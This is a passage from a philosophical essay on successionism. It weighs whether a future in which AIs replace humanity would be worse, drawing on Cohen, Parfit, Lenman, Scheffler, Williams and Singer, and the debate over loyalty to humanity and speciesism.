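Diversity is another candidate. Shiller agrees that something of value would be lost if identical artificial creatures took over the earth, however good their lives were. He answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by saying that designers could make AIs more varied than human beings are. But people who value variety don't usually care only about the number of kinds. Inventing two new languages would do little to comfort someone mourning a dying one. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this attitude, arguing that we have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when we could replace it with something somewhat more valuable. His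 view allows some replacements, but it implies that being able to make something better is not by itself a reason to give up what we have.

### What defenders of humanity lose

If no world is plainly better than another, then a world without human beings is not plainly worse, which is awkward for many opponents of successionism. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that we should preserve humans because they collectively have "absolute intrinsic value". If Kraut is right, nothing has that sort of value, including humanity. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that, if extinction were close, it might be useful to envision a successor that could preserve humanity's value and pass it on. But someone who accepts that a successor could carry our value can easily go on to ask whether it could carry more.

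The best-known argument for giving priority to preventing extinction has the same weakness. Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would cut off a history that might otherwise continue for a very long time. Foot would have asked what makes the second war a much worse state of affairs than the first. The additional deaths don't explain so large a difference, since they amount to only one per cent of humanity.

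In any case, the argument gives little reason to reject World A. If extinction is terrible mainly because the universe would lose an enormous amount of happiness, it would be much less terrible if AIs supplied that happiness instead, and they might supply more. People who defend humanity by counting future lives therefore share their main premise with the successionists who count AI lives. If they gave up plain goodness, they would have a weaker case that extinction matters more than any other disaster, but they would no longer have to worry that AIs might produce more happiness than humans.

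They would have to rely on other considerations. Rights and justice provide a complete objection if someone kills or deceives people to bring about World A, but not if couples freely choose to have no children. In that case, the remaining considerations are what is good for the people alive at the time and what they are loyal to.

Shiller thinks little remains. He cites James Lenman's *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) as a convincing argument that it is not inherently bad if humanity ends sooner rather than later. Lenman did argue that, from an impersonal and timeless point of view, it is hard to see why our inevitable extinction would be better later. But he also held that we have more particular concerns, which make sense from the standpoint of a generation living at a certain time. For instance, we care about our children, and they will care about theirs. Shiller uses only the impersonal argument.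 On Lenman's view, the lack of an impersonal reason to postpone extinction doesn't show that our attachment to humanity is unjustified.

Living people also depend on later ones in a less obvious way. Samuel Scheffler, who criticised Foot's argument, later suggested that much of what we do would seem pointless if we knew that everyone would die soon after us. Danaher proposes that artificial offspring could take the place of later people. They might for some projects, since a mathematician may not mind who builds on her theorem. But a cancer researcher works to help patients, and AIs will not get cancer. Someone who has spent her life keeping a village choir going would also care whether anyone still sings after she dies.

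Loyalty explains some of the remaining concern about AIs succeeding us. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* raises a concern that persists even if the AIs are provably conscious, exist as individuals and care about art and philosophy. People who share it may feel that such a world wouldn't be ours, without believing that it would be worse, as someone might feel about a family house after strangers have bought it and looked after it well.

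But loyalty gives reasons only to those who have it. An AI company researcher at Faggella's symposium told Vox's reporter that the human spirit will in a sense live on, because AIs have learned from human text. He said that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with humans not surviving. Without plain goodness, it is hard to prove that he is wrong to be content. His opponents can still say that being content with this outcome gives him no right to impose it on people who aren't.

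### The charge of speciesism

Vox recounts that in 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing that digital minds should take over. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous. It means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species, and Singer compares it to racism and sexism. Shiller makes a similar charge, that creatures' attachments to their own existence lead to familiar biases in favour of their own sex, race or species.

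One version of the charge is that people who prefer World H are choosing the worse world because it is theirs. This assumes a neutral ranking on which World H *is* worse. Without one, they may be choosing what is worse for AIs, or what contains less happiness, but not simply the worse world. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, gives roughly this answer. When told that a more valuable species might take our place, she asks "more valuable to whom?" and replies that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us". Both sides can give this answer, as with Korsgaard's similar view, since AIs with a point of view could say that they are valuable to themselves.

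Bernard Williams developed the thought in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006. He argued that critics of speciesism misunderstand people who put human beings first, taking them to claim a special importance for humanity in the scheme of things. Williams agreed that humanity has no such importance, because there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could have it. But that also means nobody can use that point of view to correct us. Human beings are more important *to us*, which he found unsurprising.

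To test the idea, Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who know our history well and conclude that things will never go better in this part of the universe until they have removed us. Some humans accept the aliens' reasoning and want to help. Williams thought only one question was left to ask these humans: "Which side are you on?" He also warned that trying to justify humanity's whole place in the world to some higher authority would end in self-deception if we thought we had succeeded, and in self-contempt if we saw that we had failed.

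Singer objected that people also ask Williams's question, "Which side are you on?", in wars and racial conflicts, to make any doubt about their cause look like treachery. This is a good objection to treating loyalty as decisive. Williams had tried to distinguish loyalty to humanity from racism. He thought racists seldom offer "he's white" as a reason by itself and usually invent something about intelligence or character to support it, whereas we openly say "she's a human being" and feel no need to add anything. But many racists have been open about their reasons and were no less prejudiced for it.

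We can also show that a person is prejudiced without ranking worlds. Suppose a nurse has one dose of anaesthetic and two patients, and gives it to the one in less pain because he is a compatriot. We can see that she has treated the other patient unfairly without asking which outcome is plainly better. Likewise, if an AI can suffer, an owner who leaves it in agony to save a little electricity, because it's only a machine, is prejudiced against it, whether or not one world can be plainly better than another.

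Preferring World H less clearly involves this sort of prejudice. The nurse ignored a patient who was there, whereas World A's inhabitants will never exist if World H comes about. A successionist may reply that preferences about who will exist can be prejudiced too. Someone who hoped that no more children of a certain race would be born would be a racist, even though those children don't yet exist. That is true, so we must look at why a person has the preference. The racist's hope comes from contempt for people of that race. If a person prefers World H because she finds the idea of a thinking machine disgusting, and would not care how its life went, the charge of prejudice may well be fair.

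But a Welsh speaker can hope that her great-grandchildren will speak Welsh without thinking that Welsh is a better language than English, that a Welsh-speaking Wales would be a better state of affairs, or that English speakers matter less than she does. She would be wrong to stop her neighbours' children from learning English. She could agree that English has more words and a larger literature, and still go on teaching her children Welsh.
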